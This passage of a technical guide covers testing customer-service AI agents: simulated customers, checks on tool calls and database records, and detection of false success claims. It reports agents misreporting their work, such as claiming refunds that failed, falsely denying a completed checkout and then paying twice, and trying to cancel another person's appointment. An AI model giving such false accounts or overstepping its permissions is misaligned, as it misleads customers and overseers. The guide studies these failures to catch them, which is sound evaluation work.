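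Nubank then used the procedure to develop Card Management, a successor that handles more kinds of card requests. The LLM judge decided which transfers to a person were unnecessary. The first version made unnecessary transfers in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Three revisions did worse, at 28.8% to 34.0%, and the fifth version lowered the rate to 16.0%.

This result is weaker than it looks. Alcobaça and colleagues give no confidence interval for the drop. If they ran 250 conversations per version, as for Card Delivery, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, so a 6.4-point drop could be due to chance. The team had also revised the fifth version's instructions using simulated examples, which may have fitted it to the simulator. Because the judge checked only for unnecessary transfers, an agent that never transferred anyone would get the best possible score, 0%.

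The live tests are much stronger evidence that the new agents were better. The table gives the differences with 95% intervals. The recommendation score is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not.

| Live comparison | Cases completed without asking for a person | Recommendation score |
|---|---|---|
| Card Management against Card Delivery | +4.90 points (4.08 to 5.71) | +36.69 points (32.81 to 40.57) |
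| Card Management with a new model against the same agent with the old one | +8.82 points (7.95 to 9.69) | −1.21 points (−3.97 to 1.55) |

We can't tell from the first comparison how much simulation contributed, because it compared two whole agents and customers may have preferred the new one because it could do more. To isolate the effect of simulation, Nubank would have needed another team to improve the same agent without simulation. The claim that simulation made development 4.8 times faster has a similar problem. Card Delivery took 21.2 days per version and Card Management took 4.4, but Card Management started from the earlier agent's prompts and tools.

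The model change is a better example of why screening is useful. Nubank ran 29 configurations through more than 16,000 simulated conversations, far more than it could sensibly have tried on customers. It picked Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model that left 22.6% of conversations incomplete, compared with 37.6% for the existing GPT-5.2. The simulation also showed that Qwen failed the check on retrieving status information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. The team reduced these failures by revising the instructions before the live test.

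Nubank reports no live test of a rejected version, so we don't know how often the screen rejects good ones. A company could find out by occasionally testing a rejected but harmless change, such as a different style of reply, on a small share of customers.

Two of the authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Simulated customers compared with people

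Seshadri and colleagues compared τ-bench's simulated customers with people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 retail tasks. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to those it had passed in all five. Each participant did four tasks, and GPT-4o was the agent throughout.

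The agent succeeded with American participants 45.2% of the time, close to its 50% average with simulated customers on these tasks. The gaps were larger within groups of tasks, and they ran in both directions. On tasks the agent had passed in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. On tasks it had failed in all five, it succeeded with 30.8%. Part of that second gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the same five runs were used to sort the tasks and to score them, and an agent that fails a task five times may pass it on the sixth.

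The success rate was also higher for speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A company whose simulated customers all write the same way would not find a gap between dialects.

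Conversations with simulated customers and with people also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone caused 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only about 24% of those with people, who more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. Simulation therefore gives agents little practice in handling confused customers.

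A larger comparison was less favourable to simulators. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people across all 165 τ-bench tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded with people 63.6% of the time. Most general-purpose models were easier customers, and the agent succeeded with them up to 77.8% of the time. They were politer, revealed more details at once and complained less about mistakes. Of the people's messages, 29% were short, compared with only 1% of GPT-4o's.

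Both studies used paid participants who followed written instructions, which may have made them behave more like simulated customers. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, people and simulated customers wrote about the same number of words per message. At Nubank, simulated customers wrote almost six times as much per conversation as real customers did. The gap between simulated and real customers may therefore be larger than the studies with paid participants suggest.

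### More faithful simulators

Telling the model to act like a certain kind of person often makes the simulated customer less realistic. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *RealUserSim* that instructions such as "you are an angry customer" produced caricatures, including stage directions like "sniffling". Many τ-bench tasks contain personality instructions. When Zhu and colleagues removed them, average success on the retail tasks rose from 61.4% to 68.4%, which suggests that some of the difficulty had come from unrealistic customer behaviour.

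They replaced the adjectives with examples from real conversations with chatbots, which they used to build 7,275 profiles. Each profile has up to 15 instructions about how a user writes, usually with quotations from that user. For the invented shop, a profile might contain "Leaves out greetings and punctuation: *wheres my refund*" instead of "impatient".

An LLM judge then compared simulated and real conversations on five aspects, such as writing style and pacing. Profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. The simulator already matched 93% of the time on technical knowledge without profiles, which accounted for more than three-quarters of the original 24.2%. On the other four aspects, the average match rate rose from about 7% to 33%.

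These figures come from GPT-4o, and newer simulators do much better. On the same test, *MIMESIS* (2026) reports scores of 80.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 94.0 for a small model trained to simulate users. Even when a simulator matches customers' style well, an agent's success rate may still differ from its rate with real customers. In Zhu and colleagues' τ-bench runs, adding profiles lowered success by 3 to 4 points on average, but the effect ranged from a 15.5-point drop to a 7.3-point rise, depending on which model played the customer.

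Better access to information can also make a simulated customer more realistic. In *VISTA*, Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026) built one that can both click through a website and fetch its account data directly. In 100 conversations with a shopping agent, it exposed 79 distinct failures. A version that could only use the website exposed 69, and one that could only fetch data exposed 64. Language models identified and counted the failures, so some may be false alarms.

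One example shows how an overly helpful simulated customer can hide an agent's fault. The agent asked for an order number. The new simulator gave only the number, and the agent wrongly concluded that the order didn't exist. The website-only version had picked up other account details on its way to the order page and gave them without being asked, so the agent completed the return.

### Checking a simulator

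Most of the problems above are detectable with the team's own data, and several checks take less than a day:

- Read 50 failed trials and record who caused each failure: the agent, the simulated customer or a stand-in tool. In airline tasks, Nakash and colleagues found that 28% of the standard simulator's messages missed the intent of the task. If the simulated customer causes many of the failures, fix it before changing the agent.
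- Compare simulated conversations with real ones on simple counts, such as words per conversation, the number of messages, and how often the customer gives an order number unprompted. Use different real conversations for building the simulator and for checking it, as Nubank did.
- Run several old versions of the agent whose live results are known, and see whether the simulator puts them in the right order. Include more than four if possible.
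- Run the same version several times. In one of Nubank's tests, six repeats had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a 2-point difference between versions meant little.
- Change the model that plays the customer. With the agent fixed, Seshadri and colleagues got success rates from 67.0% to 75.9% with four different models. If the better of two agent versions depends on the simulator, the team needs other evidence.
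- Call each read-only tool twice in a row and check that the results agree. With invented responses, also compare them with logged results from the real tools, including error messages.

None of these replaces trials with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. For the invented shop, ten people from outside the team could each try five scenarios in an afternoon. The group should include people who write in different dialects or are less fluent in the shop's language. Fifty conversations are too few to estimate the pass rate precisely, but they can reveal behaviour that the simulator never produces.

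Finally, the team should check that its measures of realism can detect a bad simulator. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues made simulated users misbehave in ten ways, such as approving broken work, revealing every requirement at once, or favouring one agent. They then applied four existing sets of quality measures, which detected six, five, six and none of the faults. No set detected favouritism. On VISTA's measures, simulated users who approved broken work tended to score higher than normal ones. The paper's own measures caught all ten faults, but they were designed in response to these gaps. The conversations were about building things such as apps and games, so the counts may differ in customer service.

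A team can run a small version of this test by telling the simulated customer to thank the agent and leave after any reply that sounds confident. In the invented shop, that customer would leave satisfied without her $64. If the simulator still scores as well as before, the measures fail to detect an important flaw.

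## Checking that the right tool was called with the right arguments

Code can check the tool calls in a transcript in milliseconds, so it makes sense to run these checks before an LLM judge reads the conversation.

### Seven checks, cheapest first

The cheapest check needs only a list of tools, while the most demanding ones need the business records or the scenario. In the invented shop, they are:

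1. The tool exists and the agent may use it. A call to `cancel_order` fails, because the shop never gave its agent that tool.
2. The arguments fit the schema, which is the tool's formal description of the arguments it takes and their types. A refund amount of "sixty-four" fails.
3. Every identifier came from the customer or an earlier tool result. If order number 4471 appears in neither, the agent made it up or mistyped it.
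4. The identifier belongs to the verified customer. A customer can supply a real order number that is her neighbour's.
5. The values obey the business's limits, such as the $100 cap on refunds.
6. The required calls came first. Before a refund, the agent needs a match from `verify_identity` and the order record from `get_order`.
7. The agent tried no forbidden call, including calls that the business system rejected.

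In pseudocode:

```
for call in transcript.tool_calls:
    before = transcript up to this call
    if call.tool not in allowed_tools:
        report("tool"); continue
    if not fits_schema(call):
        report("schema"); continue
    for id in identifiers(call):
        if id not in customer_messages(before) + tool_results(before):
            report("origin")
        if verified(before) and owner(id) != verified(before):
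            report("owner")
    if call.tool == "issue_refund":
        if call.amount > min(100, refundable(call.order, before)):
            report("limit")
    for needed in required_before[call.tool]:
        if needed not in successful_calls(before):
            report("order")

for call in transcript.tool_calls:
    if matches(call, scenario.forbidden):
        report("forbidden")
```

The function `refundable` calculates how much the shop still owes on the order at that point, so a second refund for the same item fails the limit check.

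The code reports every failure it finds and skips only the checks that can't run, such as looking up the owner of a malformed order number. *Prefix Executability* (2026) also logs the first failing step and whether the run eventually succeeded. Both are useful because some errors matter much less than others. An agent that leaves a field out of a lookup, reads the error message and tries again loses only a second, while one that refunds the wrong order before the right one pays out twice.

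The origin check needs to be stricter than the pseudocode shows for arguments that should come from only one source. Suppose the shop agent fetches the order first, then passes the email address and postcode in the record to `verify_identity`. The origin check would accept both values because they came from an earlier tool result, but the identity check would always succeed, no matter who is writing. For that tool, only the customer's messages should count as a source. Similarly, the shop's invoice agent should take a supplier's bank details only from the supplier's record, never from the invoice, which could be forged.

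### A $92 refund for an $84 item

The invented shop's five rules don't cover shipping, so suppose the policy owner adds that a refund for a change of mind covers only the item's price. A customer asks for a refund on a lamp 12 days after delivery. The agent verifies her identity and fetches order 5203, which lists an item price of $84, shipping of $8 and a total of $92. It then calls `issue_refund` with order 5203 and the amount 92.00.

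| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Pass | The agent may use `issue_refund` |
| Schema | Pass | The order number and the amount have the right types |
| Origin | Pass | The customer gave the order number, and `get_order` returned 92.00 |
| Owner | Pass | The order is hers |
| Limit | Fail | The shop owes her $84 |
| Required calls | Pass | The identity match and the order record came first |
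| Forbidden calls | Pass | The scenario forbids none of these calls |

The limit check catches the mistake only because it calculates what the shop owes. If it tested only against the $100 cap, the refund would pass, and the shop would lose $8 each time.

A stricter origin check that accepts only item prices could catch it too, but it could also reject a correct refund when a customer returns two items, because the total may not appear in the transcript. It is safer to apply the origin check to identifiers and recalculate amounts.

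Some wrong calls pass all seven checks. A $46 refund for the $64 kettle, for example, is under every limit. If the customer bought two kettles and the agent refunds the wrong order, the order number is still real and belongs to her. To catch these errors, the scenario must include the correct order number and amount, and the test must compare the call with them.

### Exact values, ranges and sets

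A test can compare an argument with an exact value, a range of values, or a set of acceptable values. Anthropic's sample refund test requires a refund call for at most $100. That range tests the cap well, but it would pass the $92 refund for the lamp. The table gives a suitable comparison for several arguments in the invented shop, assuming that `transfer_to_human` takes a reason and a summary.

| Argument | Comparison | Accepts | Rejects |
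|---|---|---|---|
| Order number for the kettle refund | Exact | 4417 | 4471 |
| Amount of the kettle refund | Exact, as a number | 64, 64.0, 64.00 | 46 |
| Payment date for an invoice due on 30 June | Range | Any date from today to 30 June | 1 July |
| Reason for a transfer after a burn and a threat to sue | Set | "injury", "legal threat" | "asked for a person" |
| Summary for the staff | LLM judge | Any wording that mentions the burn and the threat | A summary that leaves out the burn |

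Sets are also useful for checking lists whose order doesn't matter, such as the three invoices an agent has to put on hold.

Comparisons that are too strict cause false alarms, and these add up. If a scenario checks ten arguments and each comparison wrongly rejects 2% of correct values, about 18% of perfect runs will fail, assuming the errors are independent. Checks on the wording of replies cause false alarms too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tool-calling tests, describes a run that made all five expected calls and reached the right database state but failed because the final reply didn't contain the text "1628".

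A team can avoid many false alarms by converting values to a standard form before comparing them, but it should ignore only the differences that the real tool ignores. In Liu and colleagues' auto-reply case, a comparison that accepted "False" as text would have hidden a real fault. If it's unclear whether a difference matters, a developer can send both versions to the test system and compare the resulting records.

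### How BFCL and ToolSandbox match calls

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is the best-known public test of whether models can form correct tool calls. In its main method, software parses each call into a tree containing the function's name and arguments, then compares the tree with a reference (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*). In one item, reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a user says that a die lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

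According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the comparison allows differences in argument order and formatting, but types must match. A model could therefore put the argument `p` first, but it couldn't send "20" as text. Function names must also match exactly, including capitalization.

Tree matching works well for single calls with one right answer. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025) explains that for longer tasks, BFCL checks the final state of a simulated system, which allows different routes to the same result. The current version of BFCL has 800 multi-turn tasks. In some of them, a function or a required detail is missing, so the model can't simply make the obvious call.

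BFCL has been on version 4 since July 2025. According to LLM Reference's results page, *BFCL*, the overall score gives 40% of the weight to web search and memory tasks, 30% to multi-turn tasks, and 10% each to single calls from real users, single calls written by experts, and requests where no function is relevant. The low weight on single calls makes sense because, as *Agent-Reflex* (2026) points out, a model can be nearly perfect on the expert-written ones while failing multi-turn tasks.

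In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, human reviewers disagreed with 40 of the 200 BFCL verdicts they audited. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that BFCL's tree comparison wrongly rejects some correct calls whose arguments contain lists or records inside other records. LLM judges aren't an easy fix, because the audit found that they also make mistakes, such as accepting success claims that the evidence doesn't support. A company can use the matching method in its own tests, but a model's BFCL score is a poor guide to how well it will handle refunds, since the score doesn't depend on the company's tools or policy.

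*ToolSandbox* (2024), which has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools, allows for different routes in another way. Each scenario lists milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. The milestones form a graph that fixes the order of some events and leaves the order of others open. The score measures how closely the run matches the milestones, but drops to zero if the agent triggers a minefield event. In some scenarios a necessary tool is missing, and the agent should recognise that it can't finish the task.

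For the kettle refund, the graph would have arrows from `verify_identity` and `get_order` to `issue_refund`. The agent could look up the order before or after verifying the customer, and it could search the policy at any point.

*Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows earlier work in counting a ToolSandbox run as a success if it scores above 0.55. That threshold would be too low for the shop, where an agent that verified the customer and found her order but never paid her shouldn't pass. Anthropic still recommends partial credit, because such an agent is better than one that fails immediately. A team can use partial scores to see where runs fail, and a strict pass or fail to decide whether the agent is good enough.

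### CRM-Agent-Bench

CRM-Agent-Bench, the Salesforce benchmark from Banerjee and colleagues, combines most of these checks. Its 555 tasks cover nine business areas, including customer support, payments, travel and retail. Some tasks come from five customer-management applications that the team developed with practitioners, and others come from 22 published workflow templates. Every trial starts with fresh records and a simulated customer, and every task has a reference solution that reaches the required end state.

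Each task specifies its own checks, drawn from six families, and a run passes only if it passes all of them.

| Check family | Tasks that use it | What a run needs to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calls | 529 | Each required call succeeds as many times as the task specifies |
| Arguments | 493 | The values meet the conditions, in any successful call to the tool or in the first one, depending on the task |
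| Order | 164 | The listed calls come in the right order |
| Reply | 402 | An LLM judge finds every required point and no contradiction |
| Final state | 180 | The listed fields have the right values |
| Forbidden behaviour | 165 | The agent attempts no forbidden call or argument, and protected fields don't change |

One payments task shows how the families work together. A customer with $180 in her account asks to transfer $1,000, and when the agent says she doesn't have enough, she changes the amount to $50. The agent must call `validate_transfer` for each amount and then `execute_transfer` for $50. It must not try to execute the $1,000 transfer, and her final balance must be $130. In the run Banerjee and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed every check. The rejected $1,000 validation isn't a fault, because the agent made that call to find out whether the transfer was possible.

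Attempting a forbidden action is different, even if the system blocks it. In another task, the customer asked GPT-5.5 to cancel an appointment that belonged to someone else. The agent tried twice, and the system refused both times for that reason. The records didn't change and the LLM judge accepted the agent's reply, so the agent failed only the check on forbidden arguments. Counting the attempt as a failure is sensible because only the system stopped the cancellation, and a company's real system might not have that protection.

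The sixteen models passed between 64.32% of tasks, for GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, and 83.60%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 came second with 82.70%. The gap between the top two was five tasks, which could easily be chance, although Gemini also came first in two repeats of the whole set. Over the three rounds, Gemini passed 85.5% of tasks on average but only 78.2% all three times. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average of 56%, compared with 77% for travel, the next hardest.

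For every model, the most common failure was action mismatch, in which a required call is missing, fails, or happens too few times. It accounted for 54 to 157 failed tasks per model. But this ranking partly reflects how the benchmark labels failures. Each failed run gets a single label, and the software checks for a missing call first, so a run with both a missing call and a bad reply counts only as an action mismatch.

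A separate analysis of six agents avoids this problem. Of 592 failed runs, 257 failed in exactly one way:

| The only failed check | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reply | 110 |
| Expected calls | 86 |
| Arguments | 24 |
| Forbidden calls or arguments | 20 |
| Order | 16 |
| Final state | 1 |

Here the reply was the most common sole cause of failure. Missing calls are still a major problem, occurring in 206 of the 252 failed runs whose replies the judge had accepted. In one of these, the customer would have had no reason to complain. The agent took a $40 card payment and a $60 PayPal payment, sent both receipts and added the right number of loyalty points, but never wrote the two required audit log entries.

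On the 165 tasks that forbid something, the agents avoided all prohibited behaviour in 91.2% of trials but passed in full in only 66.8%. In 644 of the 876 failed trials, the agents did nothing prohibited but left out a required step, used a wrong value or gave a poor reply. On tasks that forbid nothing, the average pass rate was 82.1%.

An agent can avoid violations by doing very little. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest rate of avoiding forbidden behaviour, at 95.2%, but it came fourteenth overall and made the fewest tool calls per task. A company should therefore report the rate of avoided violations only alongside the full pass rate on the same tasks. The setup may also have prevented some violations, because the software around the model gave it only some of the tools on each turn.

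The benchmark's checks cover only what the task's writer listed. The argument check can accept any matching call, and the count of expected calls sets a minimum but no maximum, so the doubled checkout described earlier passed both. When Banerjee and colleagues added an unrelated $1 transfer to a correct checkout, the run still passed because the task didn't protect the balances. In a manual audit of 16 runs chosen to probe the checks, the auditor agreed with 14 verdicts and rejected two runs that the checks had accepted.

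### Should tests prescribe the steps?

Anthropic warns against testing that an agent made specific calls in a specific order. In its experience, agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate, so it is often better to grade the result than the steps. In the kettle scenario, the agent can call `verify_identity`, `get_order` and `search_policy` in any order before it issues the refund. All six orders can comply with the shop's rules, but a test that requires a fixed sequence would accept only one.

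The main evidence on the other side is the violations that Cao and colleagues found in 27–78% of τ-bench's reported successes, which they call corrupt successes. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks, with four trials per task. A run counted as a clean success only if it passed the benchmark and six further tests:

- The agent's actions complied with the policy.
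- It described the policy correctly.
- It reported data from the tools accurately.
- It did what it claimed to have done.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered her questions or explained why it couldn't.

With these conditions, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%. Mistral's fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, which put Mistral behind Kimi. No model passed all four trials cleanly on more than 24% of tasks. These are 2025 models, and current ones probably commit fewer violations.

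People checked all 131 airline runs that the study's LLM judge had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94–95% of them. Few of the flags were probably false alarms, but we don't know how many violations the judge missed.

However, most of these violations were unrelated to the order of tool calls. In the airline runs, actions that broke the policy made up only 24–35% of the violations, depending on the model. The rest were mainly false statements about policy or data, or claims about actions the agent hadn't carried out. The study is therefore strong evidence against grading only the end state, but it gives little support for prescribing a sequence of calls.

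Checking every written rule can also produce a high violation rate that has little practical significance. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench and found a procedural violation in 48 of them. The most common violation in the wider set of runs was sending the customer a message and calling a tool at the same time. The instructions forbade this, but it usually makes no difference to the customer. A company that doesn't care about such a rule should delete it instead of testing for it.

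Anthropic's position is also less extreme than it seems. Its sample refund test requires an identity check, a refund within the limit and a confirmation message, but doesn't specify their order. The disagreement is over which steps to check, and the question of order is fairly simple to settle.

Take two steps, A and B, and imagine the agent doing B first. The order matters if A determines whether B is allowed or correct, and B has an effect that the company can't fully undo. A test should enforce the order only when both conditions hold. In the invented shop:

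- The identity check must come before the refund, because it determines whether the customer may have the money, and the shop might not get it back.
- The identity check must come before any message containing order details, because the agent can't make a stranger forget them. The agent may still fetch the order first, as long as it keeps the details to itself.
- The refund must come before a message that says it has succeeded, because the payment could fail.
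- `get_order` and `search_policy` can come in either order, because both only read data.
- An entry in an audit log must exist by the end, but its position usually doesn't matter.

CRM-Agent-Bench similarly enforces an order in only 164 of its 555 tasks, and usually allows other calls between the required ones. In a control test, Banerjee and colleagues reversed two required steps of a bank transfer. The final balances matched those of the correct run, but the reversed run failed the order check. Order was the only fault in just 16 of the 592 failed runs, but the check is still worth keeping where the order protects money or private data.

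### Tests and guards

A test measures how often the agent makes a mistake. A guard is code that runs in production, between the agent and the business system, and blocks a bad call before it takes effect. An instruction to the model, such as "never refund more than $100", isn't a guard, because the model can fail to follow it.

A guard has less information than a test. It can use the call, the conversation and the records, but it doesn't have the expected result. In the invented shop, a guard can block the $92 refund for the lamp because the records show that the shop owes only $84. But a partial refund is sometimes correct, so the guard can't block the $46 refund for the $64 kettle. Only a test scenario that specifies a $64 refund can catch that mistake.

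The same check should serve as both a test and a guard when the rule has no legitimate exceptions and the software can apply it reliably at the moment of the call. In the shop, these checks cover the permitted tools, the schema, the owner of the order, the refund limit, and the identity check before a refund. The origin check works well as a test, but as a guard it could block a customer who typed "44 17" instead of 4417. If the agent makes 10,000 calls a month, a guard that wrongly blocks 0.5% of them interrupts 50 conversations. In a test, the same false alarms would only take the team some time to read. If a team is unsure about a guard, it can first run it in production without blocking anything and read the calls it would have stopped.

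When a guard blocks a call, it should return a clear reason that the agent can act on, as the payments system did with the $1,000 transfer. In the lamp case, the message could give the refundable amount, $84. If refunds over $100 need approval, the message should include that rule, because otherwise the agent might try to split the refund into two smaller ones.

A team should test the agent without its guards, on a test database, to learn how often the agent attempts a bad call and how much damage would follow if a guard failed. The team should also test with the guards on, to see whether the agent responds to a refusal by correcting the amount, trying the same call again, or telling the customer that her refund is on its way. The results should include blocked attempts, because if these become more frequent after a model update, the agent has got worse even though no money has been lost.

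When a guard and a test share code, a mistake in that code affects both. If the developer who writes `refundable` forgets to subtract shipping, the guard will allow the $92 refund and the test will pass it. The scenario for the lamp should therefore contain the figure $84, which someone has worked out from the policy rather than the code.

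## Checking the records against what the agent said it did

Tool-call checks cover what the agent sent to a business system. To find out what the system did in response, a test compares the system's records from before and after the trial. The test can then compare these records with the agent's messages to see whether the agent told the customer the truth.

### Comparing the records before and after

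Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use a simple method to check 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Google Calendar and two other office services. Software copies every database table just before the agent starts and again when it finishes, then lists every record the agent added, deleted or changed. Each task has a list of expected changes, with conditions on the fields and the number of records that should match, and a list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. If the agent makes a change that neither list covers, the run scores zero, even if the agent did everything else correctly.

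For the kettle refund in the invented shop, the lists could be:

| Part of the records | What the test expects |
|---|---|
| Refunds | Exactly one new record, for order 4417 and $64.00 |
| Order 4417 | Status changes from "delivered" to "refunded" |
| Notes on the customer's account | A new note is allowed but not required |
| Refund number, times of creation and last update | Ignore |
| Everything else, including her other orders and her address | No change |

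The test should count the records, because one that only looks for a $64 refund would pass an agent that paid it twice. If the team leaves anything out of the comparison, it should leave out individual fields rather than whole tables, and only fields that don't affect the business. Delivery dates should stay in, even though they look like timestamps, because a wrong one could make a late refund seem valid.

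A team can write the expected changes by hand or generate them with software. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), the grader replays a reference solution and compares the resulting database with the agent's. This covers every table with little work, but it rejects harmless differences, such as a note worded differently, unless the team adds exceptions.

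Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an error that such a comparison catches. A traveller asks for a quiet room, and the agent confirms that it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty. The test compares database fingerprints, as EVA-Bench does, so the run fails. An LLM judge checks only whether the reply warns that the room is subject to availability.

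### The duplicated checkout

In CRM-Agent-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed a $15.50 checkout twice. In its first turn, it correctly took the payment, sent a receipt, awarded loyalty points and logged the transaction, in that order, and told the simulated customer that she had earned 155 points, as the task required. The customer then pressed for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools hadn't returned. The agent wrongly told her that it had made up the earlier result, and later ran the whole checkout again.

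Banerjee and colleagues explain that the LLM judge still accepted the replies because they contained the correct figure of 155 points. The duplicate showed up only in the final balance of 310.

The second payment came after a false denial, when the agent said it hadn't done something that it had. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, uses the term "underclaim" for reporting failure on a successful attempt. In a payment system, an underclaim can be as costly as a false claim of success, because the natural next step is to pay again.

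The test caught the duplicate only because its writer had listed the loyalty balance. Another checkout in the same benchmark ended with three $55 payments and one receipt, and the third payment came after the customer had asked only for a receipt. That scenario didn't check the number of payments, so the run passed, although a human auditor rejected it.

### How AppWorld and STATE-Bench find unintended changes

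It is safer to protect every record by default and list the exceptions. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which agents use apps for email, payments, music and shopping, does this. According to Banerjee and colleagues, its tests specify which changes the agent must make and which others it may make, and the agent can reach that result in any way. The kettle table above has the same structure, with the note on the customer's account as an extra change that is allowed.

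Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* (2026) describes 450 tasks in travel, customer support and shopping. For tasks that change records, code compares the final state with the correct one. An LLM judge assesses tasks that involve following a procedure or giving information. Banerjee and colleagues add that the code compares modified records strictly, so an agent that changes the right booking but also alters another field should fail.

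They acknowledge that both benchmarks protect unrelated records more broadly than their own does. It is unclear how many more failures the broader comparison finds. In their analysis of six agents, 50 runs failed the check on expected final values, and 49 of those also failed a check on calls, arguments or order. However, those checks covered only the fields a test writer had listed, so the count leaves out damage elsewhere. A full comparison takes little extra work once the test database resets before each trial, so a team might as well use it.

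Even a full comparison covers only the systems it reads. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The update triggers code in the database that adds a notification nobody approved. A check that rereads the invoice finds the right status but misses the notification. They also insist that the expected result must not come from the agent's own call. Otherwise a $46 refund for the $64 kettle would match, because the agent asked for $46 and the system paid $46.

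### The claim, the tool's response and the record

To detect false success and find its cause, a test needs the agent's claim, the tool's response and the record.

Suppose the agent in the invented shop calls `issue_refund` for the kettle with the right order and amount, but the customer has closed her card account. The tool returns an error and records no refund in the shop's database. The agent then tells her, "Your $64 is on its way and should reach you within five days."

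The arguments are correct, so the checks on the call pass. The comparison of end states passes too, because a refund to a closed account can't go through and the scenario therefore expects no change. The test needs three more steps to catch the mistake:

1. A language model reads each message to the customer and lists the actions that the agent says it has done or started. Here it finds a refund of $64 on order 4417.
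2. Code looks up the matching tool call and finds the error.
3. Code searches the records for a $64 refund on order 4417 and finds none.

The language model only has to understand the message. Code decides whether the claim is true. The possible results for a refund are:

| Agent's claim | Tool's response | Record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded | Success | One refund | True claim |
| Refunded | Error, or no call | No refund | False success |
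| Refunded | Success | No refund | False success, but the fault is in the tool |
| Refunded | Timeout | One refund | True by luck, because the agent didn't check |
| Not refunded | Timeout | One refund | False denial, with a risk of paying twice |
| Not refunded | Error | No refund | Honest failure |

The record must be one the agent couldn't have created just by describing its own work. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent added both flights to the user's calendar as "confirmed" without ever having verified the booking. Anyone who checked the calendar would have believed the claim. In the shop, a ticket the agent has marked "solved" is similarly poor evidence of a refund.

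Tool errors are worth testing in their own scenarios because agents often handle them badly. In Microsoft's ThinkingBox tests of 12 models, an average of 77.5% of failed runs had a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. Telling the agent about the error may not be enough. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test with robots, agents that were told about failed actions still ended 81.2% of failed runs by claiming success, compared with 87.5% when they weren't told.

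### How common false success is

Advani's 1,730 failed runs came from 9,876 τ²-bench transcripts. The last three columns give shares of the failures:

| Domain | Transcripts | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In airline and retail, about one conversation in ten therefore ended in false success. The share of failures also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model tended to reason about why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

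Newer agents still report success when they have failed, at least with robots. Agents in *CodeActionBench* wrongly claimed success in 15% to 34% of their failed attempts, while in *RUIBench* the figures were 82% for Claude Code and 71% for Codex. A shop can't predict its refund agent's rate from figures this far apart, so it has to measure that rate itself.

### Can a model spot false success from the transcript?

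Advani compares detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each detector scores every transcript for how suspicious it is. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true success, so guessing would give 0.5. Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true successes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The false success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

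The best LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message and 0.58 on full transcripts. Giving it the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help. Simple text classifiers, which learn the words and word pairs that tend to occur in false successes, scored about 0.83 on tasks outside their training data.

A reviewer who read the 10% of transcripts that a classifier ranked as most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, and half of what they read would be false alarms. Advani reports only 13% for the best judge, but comparing the two is unfair because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's transcripts and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could therefore place only 22% of the false successes in its top 10%. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes,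 so it gives a fairer comparison.

Advani's labels are also weak because they depend on the wording of the closing message. The labelling software looked for phrases such as "successfully" in messages that didn't admit failure. The classifiers then learned from the same kind of text, although hiding the 30 most informative terms barely changed their scores. More seriously, the software never checked the agent's specific claim against the record. If an agent refunded a kettle, forgot to update the customer's address and closed with "your refund has been processed", the run would count as a false success even though the statement was true.

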